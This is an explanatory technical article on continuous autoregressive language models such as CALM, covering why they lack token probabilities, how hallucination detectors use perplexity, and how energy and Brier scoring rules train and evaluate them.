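# Likelihood-free scoring rules as confidence signals in continuous autoregressive language models

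## What is lost when a language model predicts vectors, and what is a scoring rule?

Nearly all widely used language models generate text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. They compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary before choosing one. A continuous autoregressive language model instead predicts a vector, or list of real numbers, and a second network turns the vector into one or more tokens. "Autoregressive" means that each prediction depends on the earlier ones. Predicting vectors can reduce the computation needed to generate text, but it removes the token probabilities on which much of the training, evaluation and monitoring of language models depends. For training and evaluation, researchers who build continuous models have turned to scoring rules, an older statistical tool. It is much less clear whether scoring rules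 can help with monitoring.

### Token probabilities and what monitors do with them

At each position an ordinary model computes one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026), a paper on distilling such models into faster ones, gives the standard formula for the probability of token j:

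P(next token = j) = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Here ℓⱼ is the logit of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny, so people use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A model that split its probability equally among ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10.

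Suppose a model writes a four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05. The whole answer has a probability of 0.018, a log-likelihood of about −4.0 and a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity on human-written text measures how well a model predicts language, and it has long been a standard benchmark. The same calculation on the model's own output gives a confidence signal. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses the average log-probability of the generated answer as a proxy for the model's confidence in it, and the average log-probability of the prompt as a proxy for how typical the prompt is of the language the model has learned. A user might want to flag unreliable answers with the first and unusual prompts with the second. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses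 a related signal, token-level entropy, as a baseline. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which token it then picks.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of hallucination (fluent output that is factually wrong or unsupported), including perplexity, on 17 datasets. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong output as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, perplexity reached 0.76 on question answering and 0.83 on a tool-use dataset. Asking the same model to state its confidence in words gave 0.68 on question answering, and the best detector with access to the model's internal activations gave 0.82. But perplexity was inconsistent, falling to 0.51 on scientific reasoning with a smaller Llama model and to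 0.54 on summarization with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Averaging may cause some of the weakness. In the four-token example above, the token with probability 0.05 could be the invented date or name, and the mean hides it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) builds a detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score, from the whole distribution of token entropies. This detector still needs the logits, but on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models it beat every other detector that needs only one pass and no access to model internals, and it was statistically indistinguishable from methods that generate many answers.

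So the probabilities from an ordinary model give a confidence signal of middling quality with almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them to generate text. Methods that compare several generated answers need no probabilities, but generating the extra answers takes more computation.

### One generation step of CALM

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that a token carries little information, only 15 to 18 bits with vocabularies of roughly 32,000 to 256,000 entries. To fit a whole phrase into one prediction, the vocabulary would have to grow exponentially, and the softmax over it would take too much computation. Their system, CALM, packs K consecutive tokens into one vector and predicts that vector, which cuts generation steps by a factor of K. In their main experiments, K is 4, and the smallest CALM model came close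 to a small conventional model on their benchmark with 44% fewer training operations.

An autoencoder does the packing, using one network (the encoder) to compress the chunk into a vector and another (the decoder) to recover the tokens. Shao and colleagues found that ten dimensions were enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens from a four-token chunk. But a slight error in the vector could make it decode into unrelated text, and any model that predicts vectors will make slight errors. To fix this, they made the encoder output a small cloud of vectors for each chunk instead of a single point, randomly dropped parts of the vector and the input during training, and widened the vector to 128 dimensions. The decoder could then recover over 99.9% of tokens even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 was added to every coordinate.

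With the autoencoder trained and frozen, generation proceeds as follows.

1. The four most recent tokens enter the model, and a small network compresses them into a single input.
2. A Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, combines this input with everything before it and produces a hidden state h, a vector that summarizes the context.
3. The generative head, a small network on top of the Transformer, takes h together with a vector of fresh random noise ε, each entry of which is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A stack of blocks refines the noise step by step, mixing in h each time, and outputs a 128-dimensional latent vector z.
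4. The decoder turns z into logits for each of the four positions and picks the top token at each.
5. The four tokens go back to step 1.

Only step 3 is random. Given the same context but different noise, the head produces a different vector, which may decode to the same tokens or to different ones. The head holds only about 10% of the model's parameters, so drawing several vectors from one context takes far less compute than running the whole model several times. Shao and colleagues tried the more obvious design of feeding z straight back into the Transformer, but performance dropped noticeably, which they attributed to the difficulty of unpacking such a compact input.

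### Why nobody can read off the probability

An ordinary language model computes probabilities and then samples from them, whereas CALM generates a sample without computing probabilities. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) distinguishes prescribed models, which specify a formula for the likelihood of an outcome, from implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating outcomes. CALM's head is an implicit model, as are the image-generating networks known as GANs.

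An implicit model still defines a distribution, but computing its density is difficult. A very simple head might draw a number ε uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 and output z = 2ε. The outputs are uniform over an interval of length 2, so their density there is ½. This calculation works because each output comes from exactly one value of ε and the stretching factor is known. For a deep nonlinear network, one would have to find the entire region of noise space that produces a given set of outputs, integrate over it, and then differentiate the result with respect to every output dimension. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan explain that this is intractable when the network has no convenient inverse, because the region usually can't be determined, and even when it can, the integral is often unknown. Nothing in the design of CALM's head makes it invertible.

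A user cares about text more than about vectors, and the probability of a chunk of text is a further step away. It is

P(chunk | context) = the probability, over the noise ε, that decoder(head(h, ε)) = chunk

This is a well-defined number between 0 and 1, and one can estimate it by running the head many times and counting. But with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens there are 2⁶⁰ (more than 10¹⁸) possible four-token chunks, and most chunks the model could reasonably produce will not appear twice in a small batch of samples.

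The decoder in step 4 uses a softmax to assign each token a probability given z, and a monitor could record these probabilities. Shao and colleagues trained the decoder to reconstruct chunks from their own vectors, so the probabilities measure how clearly a vector determines its tokens. They don't measure how likely the head was to produce that vector. If the head produces the vector for a false date, the decoder will still give that date a probability near 1.

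Two features of the design make this worse. The autoencoder handles each chunk without seeing the surrounding text, so the decoder's probabilities cannot reflect how badly a chunk fits the prompt. It was also trained to stay accurate when the vector is somewhat off, which should keep those probabilities high when the head has made a modest error. A vector far from anything the encoder produces might still spread the decoder's softmax over many tokens, but that would be a sign of a malfunctioning head and of little use for judging whether a fluent sentence is true.

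### Other ways to predict a vector

Some continuous models keep a computable density by having the network output the parameters of a known distribution. GIVT, an image model from 2023, predicts a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), whose density at any point is simple to compute, and it trains by maximum likelihood much as a token model does. Shao, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization*, the forerunner of CALM for images, object that this approach can represent only Gaussian mixtures. Chintha, Biringa and colleagues (2026), in *Next Token or Vector?*, use a single Gaussian in 512 dimensions, which is even simpler. Their system, CADENCE, predicts vectors for the one to five tokens after the immediate next one, and a small router uses the predicted means and variances, along with the context, to decide how far ahead to draft. An ordinary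 language model then checks each draft and keeps the part that matches its own top choices, so CADENCE still has token probabilities. In these designs, however, the computable density is over vectors, and turning it into the probability of a piece of text would mean integrating over every vector that decodes to that text.

Diffusion heads start from noise and remove it over many iterations. They can represent complicated distributions, but the iterations reduce the speed that motivated vector prediction. Shao and colleagues compared such heads inside CALM, using 100 iterations by default. The diffusion head did clearly worse than their single-step head. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, learned faster at first and got near its best quality in four iterations, though it ended somewhat lower.

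*Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) uses no decoder. The model predicts one vector per token and outputs the vocabulary entry whose embedding is nearest. Training combines squared error with a loss that pulls the prediction towards the right token's embedding and away from those of wrong tokens. The model has no softmax likelihood either, and its closest thing to an uncertainty measure is how near the predicted vector is to each candidate embedding.

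### Grading a forecast

CALM's head produces samples but no likelihoods, so the model can't be trained by maximum likelihood or evaluated with perplexity. It needs another measure of how good a predicted distribution is once the real continuation is known.

Meteorologists faced a version of this problem decades ago. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and it rains, how good was the forecast? Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the modern answer to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a grading scheme that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that takes a predicted distribution P and the outcome y that actually occurred, and returns a number. If outcomes really follow a distribution Q, the forecaster who announces P can expect, on average, the score

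S(P, Q) = the mean of S(P, y) over outcomes y drawn from Q

With higher scores counting as better, the rule is proper if

S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q) for all P and Q

This means that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so any other forecast has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this orientation, in which higher scores are better, as does the CALM work. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that most of the recent literature treats the score as a penalty to minimize, which reverses the inequality.

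Gneiting and Raftery show that ordinary accuracy, which scores a forecast 1 if the outcome rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who says 51% and one who says 99% get the same score as long as they favour the same outcome, so training a model on this rule does not push it to get its confidence right.

The most familiar strictly proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, S(P, y) = log P(y). The cross-entropy loss that trains ordinary language models is the negative of this score averaged over the tokens of a text, although it is not usually called a scoring rule. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss.

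Under the logarithmic score, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. This isn't the case if the score is P(y) itself, the probability placed on what happened. Suppose "yes" follows a context 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%, and a model assigns probability p to "yes". If the score is P(y), the model's expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The expected logarithmic score is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7.

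| Probability given to "yes" | Expected score, paying P(y) | Expected score, paying log P(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −∞ |

Using P(y) as the score rewards a model for overstating its certainty, and the same happens with continuous outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery take outcomes that follow a standard bell curve and compare a forecast of that same curve with one that puts all its probability in a narrow band around zero. The accurate forecast scores about 0.28 on average. The narrow one scores up to 0.40, even though it assigns zero probability to the range where almost all outcomes fall.

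The logarithmic score fixes this, but it needs P(y), which CALM cannot supply. José-Miguel Bernardo showed in 1979, under regularity conditions, that any proper rule that depends on a predicted density only through its value at the point that occurred must be the logarithmic score, up to rescaling and a term that does not depend on the forecast. Any other proper rule for densities must therefore use more than that one value. The Hyvärinen score, which underlies diffusion models, uses the slope and curvature of the log-density at the same point, which CALM's head does not supply either. Other rules use the whole predicted distribution, and some of these suit a model that can only produce samples, because samples carry information about the whole distribution. The energy score and the Brier score are both strictly proper and need only samples. The energy score uses distances between vectors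 and trains CALM's head, while the Brier score uses matches between pieces of text and is used to evaluate it.

Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution, and no other, gets the best score on average. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual scores. In the example above, the honest model gets a poor score 30% of the time even though its forecast is right. Gneiting and Raftery add that comparing scores across different sets of situations takes considerable care, since some situations are harder to predict than others. A poor score on one chunk may therefore come from a bad forecast or from a good forecast of something unpredictable.

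The larger difficulty for monitoring is that a score needs an outcome. In training and on benchmarks, the outcome is text that has already been written. A monitor on a deployed model has to give its warning before anyone knows the right answer. Monitors of ordinary models therefore use the model's own output as y, and the generation log-probability is the logarithmic score computed this way. Propriety doesn't justify this substitution, because it concerns outcomes that come from the world, not from the model. The justification is empirical, and in Li and colleagues' results the substitution ranges from useful to worthless depending on the task. CALM doesn't allow even this substitution, because there is no log P(y) to evaluate. A monitor for CALM has only samples to work with, and it is an open question whether any number computed from them, without a reference outcome, can indicate that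 a particular output is unreliable or a particular input unusual.

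## How does the energy score train a model that can only be sampled?

CALM's generative head produces vectors without densities, so its training loss has to work from the vectors alone. The energy score does this by measuring distances. For a predicted distribution P and an outcome y, it is

S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖^α − 2 E‖x − y‖^α

Here x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from P, E is the average over such samples, ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between vectors, and α is an exponent the designer chooses, usually 1.

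The second term worsens the score as the samples land farther from the outcome, so it rewards accuracy. The first term rewards spread by improving the score as the samples land farther from each other. But scattering the samples widely also makes the second term worse, because most of them then miss the outcome.

When α = 1 and the outcome is a single number rather than a vector, the energy score is a rescaled continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of weather forecast quality. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) give a formula for the CRPS in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. For each threshold z, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, subtracts 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 if it was not, and squares the result. The CRPS is the sum of these squares over all thresholds. The energy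 score uses distances instead because vectors have no natural order and so no obvious thresholds.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the outcome is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and α = 1. The truthful forecast has the same distribution. Two samples from it differ by 2 half of the time, so the first term is 1. A sample misses the outcome by 2 half of the time, so the average miss is also 1, and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A forecast that is always 1 has no spread and always misses by 1, so its score is 0 − 2 = −2.

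At α = 2 the distances are squared. The truthful forecast now has a spread term of 2 and an average squared miss of 2, so it scores 2 − 4 = −2. The forecaster who always predicts 1 also scores −2, so the truthful forecast no longer scores higher.

| Forecast | Expected score, α = 1 | Expected score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely (the truth) | −1 | −2 |
| Always 1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 or 3, equally likely | −2 | −2 |
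| 0 with probability 0.9, 2 with probability 0.1 | −1.64 | −3.28 |

At α = 2, every forecast with a mean of 1 scores −2, including the one in the third row, which predicts only values that never occur.

Suppose the two outcomes are the latent vectors of two different phrases, either of which could come next. A model trained on squared error learns to output the point halfway between them, which may decode to neither phrase. In *ESP*, a paper on robot control, Makabe, Kim and Matsushita (2026) prove the general result that squared error trains a model to output the mean. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the model's output and the true mean, plus the scatter of the outcomes around that mean. The model's output affects only the first term, which reaches zero only if the model ignores its noise input and produces the mean every time. In a test where the right answer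 lay on one of two branches, 0.7% of the predictions from a network trained on squared error fell close to either branch, compared with 96.2% from a network with the same basic architecture trained on the energy score.

Using plain distance instead of squared distance does not solve the problem. With α = 1 and no spread term, the truthful forecast and the constant forecast in the example above both score −2. *Efficient Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on SLED, a system that generates speech as a sequence of continuous vectors. The word error rate, which measures how far a speech recogniser's transcript of the generated audio departs from the intended text, was 1.59% with the full energy loss and 40.60% without the spread term. The model trained without the spread term usually failed to produce speech at all.

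### Why the true distribution gets the best score

A table of four forecasts is no proof that the truth beats every alternative. The proof goes through a quantity called the generalized energy distance. If outcomes y follow the true distribution Q, it is

D(P, Q) = 2 E‖x − y‖^α − E‖x′ − x″‖^α − E‖y′ − y″‖^α

where y′ and y″ are two more independent outcomes from Q. The first two terms are the expected energy score with its sign reversed. The third doesn't involve the model. It equals the expected score of the true distribution, so

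D(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q)

The energy distance is therefore the expected score a model loses by predicting P when the truth is Q. Raising the expected score is equivalent to shrinking this distance, and the score is strictly proper if the distance is positive whenever P and Q differ.

For single numbers and α = 1, this is easy to see, because D has another form:

D(P, Q) = 2 ∫ (F_P(z) − F_Q(z))² dz

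F_P(z) and F_Q(z) are the probabilities that P and Q give to values of at most z. A squared difference can't be negative, and the integral is zero only if the two functions agree. In the last row of the table, they differ by 0.4 everywhere between 0 and 2, so D is 2 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.64, the gap between −1 and −1.64.

The argument extends to vectors because the length of a vector's projection onto a line, averaged over all directions of the line, is proportional to the vector's length. The energy distance between two distributions of vectors is therefore proportional to the average, over all directions, of the one-dimensional energy distance between their projections. It can be zero only if the projections match in every direction, which means the distributions are identical. Gábor Székely proved in 2003 that this result holds for every α strictly between 0 and 2, and Gneiting and Raftery later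 gave a different and more general proof.

At α = 2 the argument fails, because the spread terms cancel and D becomes 2‖mean of P − mean of Q‖². The score is then proper but not strictly proper, since it can't distinguish distributions with the same mean.

### From two samples to CALM's loss

Nobody can compute the averages in the energy score exactly for a neural network, but samples give an estimate. With two samples x₁ and x₂ and α = 1, the loss (the negative of the score) is

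‖x₁ − y‖ + ‖x₂ − y‖ − ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The first two terms each average E‖x − y‖ and the third averages E‖x′ − x″‖, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Individual estimates are noisy, however. In the two-outcome example, suppose the outcome is 0. The truthful forecast produces the pairs (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) equally often, with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4. These average to the correct value of 1, but no single pair gives it. The constant forecast always has a loss of 2, so the truthful forecast has the higher loss on one draw in four.

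Training needs only one real outcome per context. *Latent-driven Imputation and Forecasting for partially observed Time Series (LIFTS)* (2026), which trains time-series models this way, notes that the average stays unbiased when each history has a single observed continuation, as long as the model's own samples are independent. Language models depend on this property because a long passage rarely occurs twice in a training corpus with different continuations.

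CALM uses more samples. At each step the head produces N candidate vectors z̃₁, …, z̃_N from the same hidden state with different noise, and the autoencoder supplies M target vectors z₁, …, z_M for the real next chunk. The loss for that step is

(2 / NM) Σₙ Σₘ ‖zₘ − z̃ₙ‖ − (1 / N(N − 1)) Σₙ≠ₖ ‖z̃ₙ − z̃ₖ‖

The total loss sums this over all the chunks in a text. Shao and colleagues set N = 8 and M = 100, so each chunk involves 800 distances between candidates and targets, and 28 between pairs of candidates.

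Using N² instead of N(N − 1) as the divisor would count each candidate's zero distance to itself and shrink the spread term, by half when N = 2. This would train the model to be overconfident. *MUNDO* (2026), which presents a generative model that adds finer time steps to coarse data, warns against this error and uses the N(N − 1) version, which forecasters call the "fair" estimator.

Training adjusts the head's parameters to lower this loss. At α = 1, each target pulls a candidate towards itself and each of the other candidates pushes it away, with forces that don't depend on distance. The divisors limit the combined push of the other seven candidates to the maximum combined pull of the targets. If all the candidates are on the same side of the real vector, the pull outweighs the push and they move towards it. Over many similar contexts with different continuations, the pulls point in different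 directions, and the pushes keep the candidates from settling at the midpoint.

The targets are drawn from the autoencoder's posterior, the Gaussian distribution over vectors that the encoder assigns to a given chunk. A single draw would be a valid target, but a noisy one. With a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each of 128 dimensions, a draw typically lies 0.3 × √128, or about 3.4, from the mean. Averaging the loss over 100 draws removes most of this noise without changing the expected loss. Drawing more targets takes almost no computation because the distribution is known, while every extra candidate requires another run of the head.

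### Sample counts, exponents and heads

Shao and colleagues tested these choices on a small version of CALM with 12 Transformer layers, trained for 50,000 steps. They measured the quality of the generated text with BrierLM, their own metric, where higher is better.

| Candidates N | Targets M | BrierLM | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.37 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.53 | 0.91 |
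| 8 | 100 | 4.70 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 100 | 4.72 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.50 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 16 | 4.56 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 200 | 4.67 | 1.07 |

More samples help up to about the default setting and do little after that. Going from 2 candidates to 8 adds 0.33 points, and going from 8 to 12 adds 0.02. Using 200 targets did slightly worse than using 100, although Shao and colleagues write that more samples consistently improve the score. They report one figure per setting, so gaps of two or three hundredths of a point could be chance. Six times as many candidates take only 38% more training compute because the head is a small part of the model.

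The exponent has a much larger effect. BrierLM was 4.70 at α = 1, 4.42 at 1.25, 4.46 at 1.5 and 4.30 at 1.75. At α = 2 it fell to 0, as the theory predicts for a loss that depends only on the mean. Image generation also failed at α = 2 in EAR (energy-based autoregression), the system Shao and colleagues built before CALM. Its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 188, compared with single digits for the exponents between 1 and 2.

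At α = 0.75, CALM's training failed outright, even though the score is strictly proper there. The EAR paper explains why. The push between two candidates a distance r apart has strength αr^(α−1), which is always 1 at α = 1 but grows without limit as r shrinks when α is below 1. At the start of training, the candidates nearly coincide because the head has not yet learned to use its noise. Strict propriety guarantees that the best possible model is the true one, but not that training can reach it. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, pass on the standard recommendation to use small exponents for data with many extreme values, for which the averages at larger exponents may not exist. The unbounded push limits how small an exponent can be used to train a neural network by gradients. CALM probably doesn't need a small exponent, because its autoencoder's training keeps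 the latent vectors close to a standard bell curve.

CALM also tested a diffusion head and a flow-matching head, and neither did as well as the energy-trained one. For a fair comparison, both alternatives received eight copies of each hidden state in training, to match the eight candidates in the energy loss. With a good numerical solver, flow matching produced decent text in two iterations, while diffusion needed many iterations to produce valid output.

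### The scores behind the other heads

The EAR paper argues that the rival heads also maximize strictly proper scores, though different ones. GIVT trains its Gaussian mixtures by maximum likelihood, which maximizes the logarithmic score. CADENCE's Gaussian heads do the same for text.

If a head outputs a single bell curve with a fixed width, the logarithmic score reduces to squared error, and the model learns only the curve's centre. The EAR team trained such a model and tried a range of widths when generating images. A well-chosen width gave images of recognisable quality, but they were still substantially worse than those from the energy-trained model.

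Diffusion heads correspond to the Hyvärinen score. For a predicted density p, it is

S(P, y) = −2 tr(∇² log p(y)) − ‖∇ log p(y)‖²

The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the slope of the log-density at the outcome, and the trace of the matrix of second derivatives is its total curvature. For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is 2/σ² − (y − μ)²/σ⁴. If the true standard deviation is τ and the mean is correct, the expected score is 2/σ² − τ²/σ⁴, which is highest at σ = τ.

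This score is attractive because it works for a density known only up to a constant factor, which vanishes when one takes the slope of the log density. Its expected value is, up to a term that doesn't depend on the model, minus the average squared difference between the model's slopes and the true ones. A diffusion model learns these slopes at many levels of added noise, then follows them step by step from pure noise to a sample. (The diffusion literature calls the slope itself the "score".) Sampling takes many steps because the network has learned only which direction to move from each point. The energy score is computed from finished samples, so the head can learn to produce one in a single pass.

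### From forecast verification to text

The energy score was used in statistics, then for images and speech, before it was applied to language models. Gneiting and Raftery presented it as the extension of the CRPS to vectors, and forecasters used it for quantities such as wind speed at several places or times. Machine-learning researchers began using it as a training loss in the 2010s. Makabe and colleagues cite DISCO Nets, a 2016 system that estimated hand poses from depth images.

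EAR brought the energy score to autoregressive models in 2025. It generates an image as a set of continuous vectors, replaces the softmax layer with a small network that takes random noise as input, and trains with the two-sample loss given above. On the ImageNet benchmark, the largest EAR model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 1.97, where lower is better. MAR, a model of similar size with a diffusion head, reached 1.55 at its best. EAR took about a second to generate an image, while MAR took nearly ten times as long to generate one of comparable quality. At the normal learning rate, EAR's training collapsed after several epochs, and Shao and colleagues stabilized it by training the small network at a quarter of the rate used for the rest of the model.

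SLED then applied the energy score to speech. Its Transformer predicts 75 vectors of 128 dimensions for each second of audio, and a head of about 35 million parameters turns each hidden state into a sample in one pass. VALL-E, which generates discrete speech tokens, needs a second network of about 159 million parameters to complete each frame, and SLED did better on all the measures that Ma and colleagues compared. They also suggest why an earlier speech model, MELLE, succeeded with a regression loss, which should have failed. Its designers had added a term that rewards differences between neighbouring frames. Neighbouring frames of speech are so alike that they resemble two samples from the same step, so the added term may have acted as a rough spread term. Ma and colleagues did not test this directly.

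CALM applied the method to text later in 2025, using more candidates and drawing targets from the autoencoder's cloud. Most applications since then have been outside language. *Energy-based Autoregressive Generation for Neural Population Dynamics* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies EAR's loss and head to recordings of brain cells and generates synthetic activity 96.9% faster than a diffusion method. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) applies the energy score to models of chaotic physical systems. During training, the model runs forward from a real starting state, and the loss averages the scores at every point along the trajectory it generates. CALM's loss instead scores each chunk given the real preceding text, so the model never trains on contexts that contain its own mistakes.

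The robot study by Makabe and colleagues is the cleanest recent comparison with flow matching, because the two heads share an architecture, a frozen backbone and training data. On a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the energy-trained head succeeded in 91.8% of attempts using one network evaluation, and the flow-matching head in 89.1% using ten. That lead is modest, given three training runs per head. The energy-trained head was also much faster, taking 3.35 milliseconds per action chunk against 28.39. Each of its training steps took 3.81 times as long as a flow-matching step, because it had to produce and compare eight candidates. But it needed about a quarter as many steps, so on one group of tasks the two heads reached about 93% success in nearly the same training time.

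Continuous speech models in 2026 have largely used diffusion or flow matching instead of the energy score. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), from Tencent, where CALM also originated, uses a diffusion head. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model with a flow-matching head, distilled so that it starts producing speech within 54 to 85 milliseconds. *AudioCALM* (2026), despite its name, also uses flow matching. Distillation weakens the main practical argument for the energy score, which is that iterative heads are slow. In text, *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) also uses a scoring rule, but it applies a Brier-type squared score to token identities in a flow model.

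### Where the energy score is weak

Forecasters have argued for more than a decade about whether the energy score detects errors in how the parts of a vector depend on each other. Pinson and Tastu tested it in 2013 on two-dimensional Gaussian data. The score detected errors in the mean but responded weakly to errors in the variance and especially in the correlation. Alexander and colleagues report that in the worst case of that test, forecasting no correlation when the true correlation was perfect changed the score by only 7%. Scheuerer and Hamill found the same insensitivity in 2015 with 5 and 15 dimensions.

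Ziel and Berk reach the opposite conclusion. They object that the size of a change in the score means little by itself. The less the difference between two forecasters' scores varies from one occasion to the next, the easier a 7% change is to detect. So they used a statistical test that compares the average difference with its variability, and by that standard the energy score did about as well as its rivals, including on errors of dependence.

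Alexander and colleagues then ran a more realistic trial, fitting eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, with eight series in each set. They treated each model in turn as the truth and tested how well a score could distinguish it from the others. One version of the variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill designed to examine differences between pairs of components, did better than the energy score. But it can't replace the energy score because it isn't strictly proper. An error that shifts every component by the same amount leaves all the differences unchanged, so the variogram score can't detect it.

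CALM uses 128 dimensions, far more than eight or fifteen, and the projection argument above suggests why the problem grows with dimension. A randomly chosen direction in a high-dimensional space mixes a little of every coordinate, so an error in the relationship between two of them hardly shows in any one projection. The size of the effect can be calculated for normally distributed vectors whose coordinates come in perfectly correlated pairs. In two dimensions, a forecast that gets each coordinate right but treats them all as independent scores about 7% worse than the correct forecast, as in Pinson and Tastu's case. In 128 dimensions, with 64 such pairs, it scores about 0.1% worse. *MUNDO* also lists as a limitation that the energy score is weak at detecting errors in spatial dependence in high dimensions when samples are few.

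How much this hurts CALM is unclear. Its latent vectors don't follow simple bell curves, and a faint but consistent signal can accumulate over its training set of about 230 billion tokens. The signal can't be too faint, because the model does learn to produce sensible chunks. But judging a single chunk involves no averaging over billions of cases, so a difference of 0.1% would disappear in the sampling noise. For a single output, distances between latent vectors are therefore probably better at detecting a large displacement than a subtly wrong combination of coordinates.

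The energy score can also train a model poorly on rare outcomes. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, point out that the energy score, like other proper scores, spreads its training signal in proportion to how common the data are. A model with unlimited capacity would still learn the true distribution, but a real one tends to be less accurate where data are scarce. In a synthetic test, they used the energy score to train a diffusion-type model on outcomes that formed two clusters, and the model consistently gave too little probability to the smaller one, which held 40% of the true probability. They corrected this by adding a second loss that measured the harm from acting on a bad forecast, which requires knowing in advance which errors are harmful. No one seems to have checked whether the same problem occurs with text, but if CALM's head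 has this tendency, its samples will include less common continuations too rarely and make the model look more certain than the data warrant.

The last limitation is that the loss has no fixed scale. Even if the next chunk is completely predictable and the head has learned its cloud perfectly, two draws from that cloud lie about 0.3 × √256, or 4.8, apart, so the loss averages about 4.8. An autoencoder with tighter clouds would lower this average without making the language model any better, and an ordinary token model has no latent vectors to score. Shao and colleagues therefore rule out the energy loss as a benchmark and evaluate CALM on the text it decodes.

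## How can a Brier score be computed from samples, and does it track perplexity?

The energy loss cannot rank models with different autoencoders, because each autoencoder sets its own scale of distances. Even a useless latent space can have a low loss. If an encoder mapped every chunk to the same point, any head could reach a loss of zero by producing that point, but the decoder could no longer distinguish the chunks. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), a review of models that generate text by removing noise from embeddings, describes the same problem in those models, where making all the embeddings identical minimizes the denoising error.

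Developers still have to compare models with different latent spaces, at least when choosing an autoencoder. Shao and colleagues trained the same small language model on top of six autoencoders and used BrierLM, which scores decoded text, to compare the results. The model scored 3.99 with a plain autoencoder. Adding the usual penalty that pulls latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution lowered the score to 3.48, because 71 of the 128 latent dimensions came to hold only noise. A modified penalty that prevents this raised the score to 4.13, and randomly dropping tokens and latent entries while training the autoencoder raised it to 4.70.

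Perplexity has a property that Shao and colleagues wanted to keep. If real continuations follow a distribution Q, the average negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

E[−log P(y)] = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when the model's distribution P equals Q and positive otherwise. The entropy of the text, H(Q), is the same for every model, so a difference in perplexity between two models reflects only how far each model's distribution is from Q. The Brier score has the same structure, and samples are enough to estimate it.

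### The Brier score

For a discrete outcome y, the Brier score is

S(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σₓ P(x)²

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. This equals 1 minus the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with a 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The score is 1 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and −1 for one who was certain and wrong. The first term rewards probability placed on the actual outcome, and the second penalizes concentrated forecasts.

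Averaging over outcomes from Q gives 2 Σ P(x)Q(x) − Σ P(x)², and completing the square turns this into

S(P, Q) = Σₓ Q(x)² − Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))²

The model affects only the squared error, which is zero only when P = Q, so the score is strictly proper. In the earlier example where "yes" follows 70% of the time, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58. The expected score falls to 0.50 at a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, and to 0.40 at a probability of 1. Under the naive score P(y), a probability of 1 had the highest expected score.

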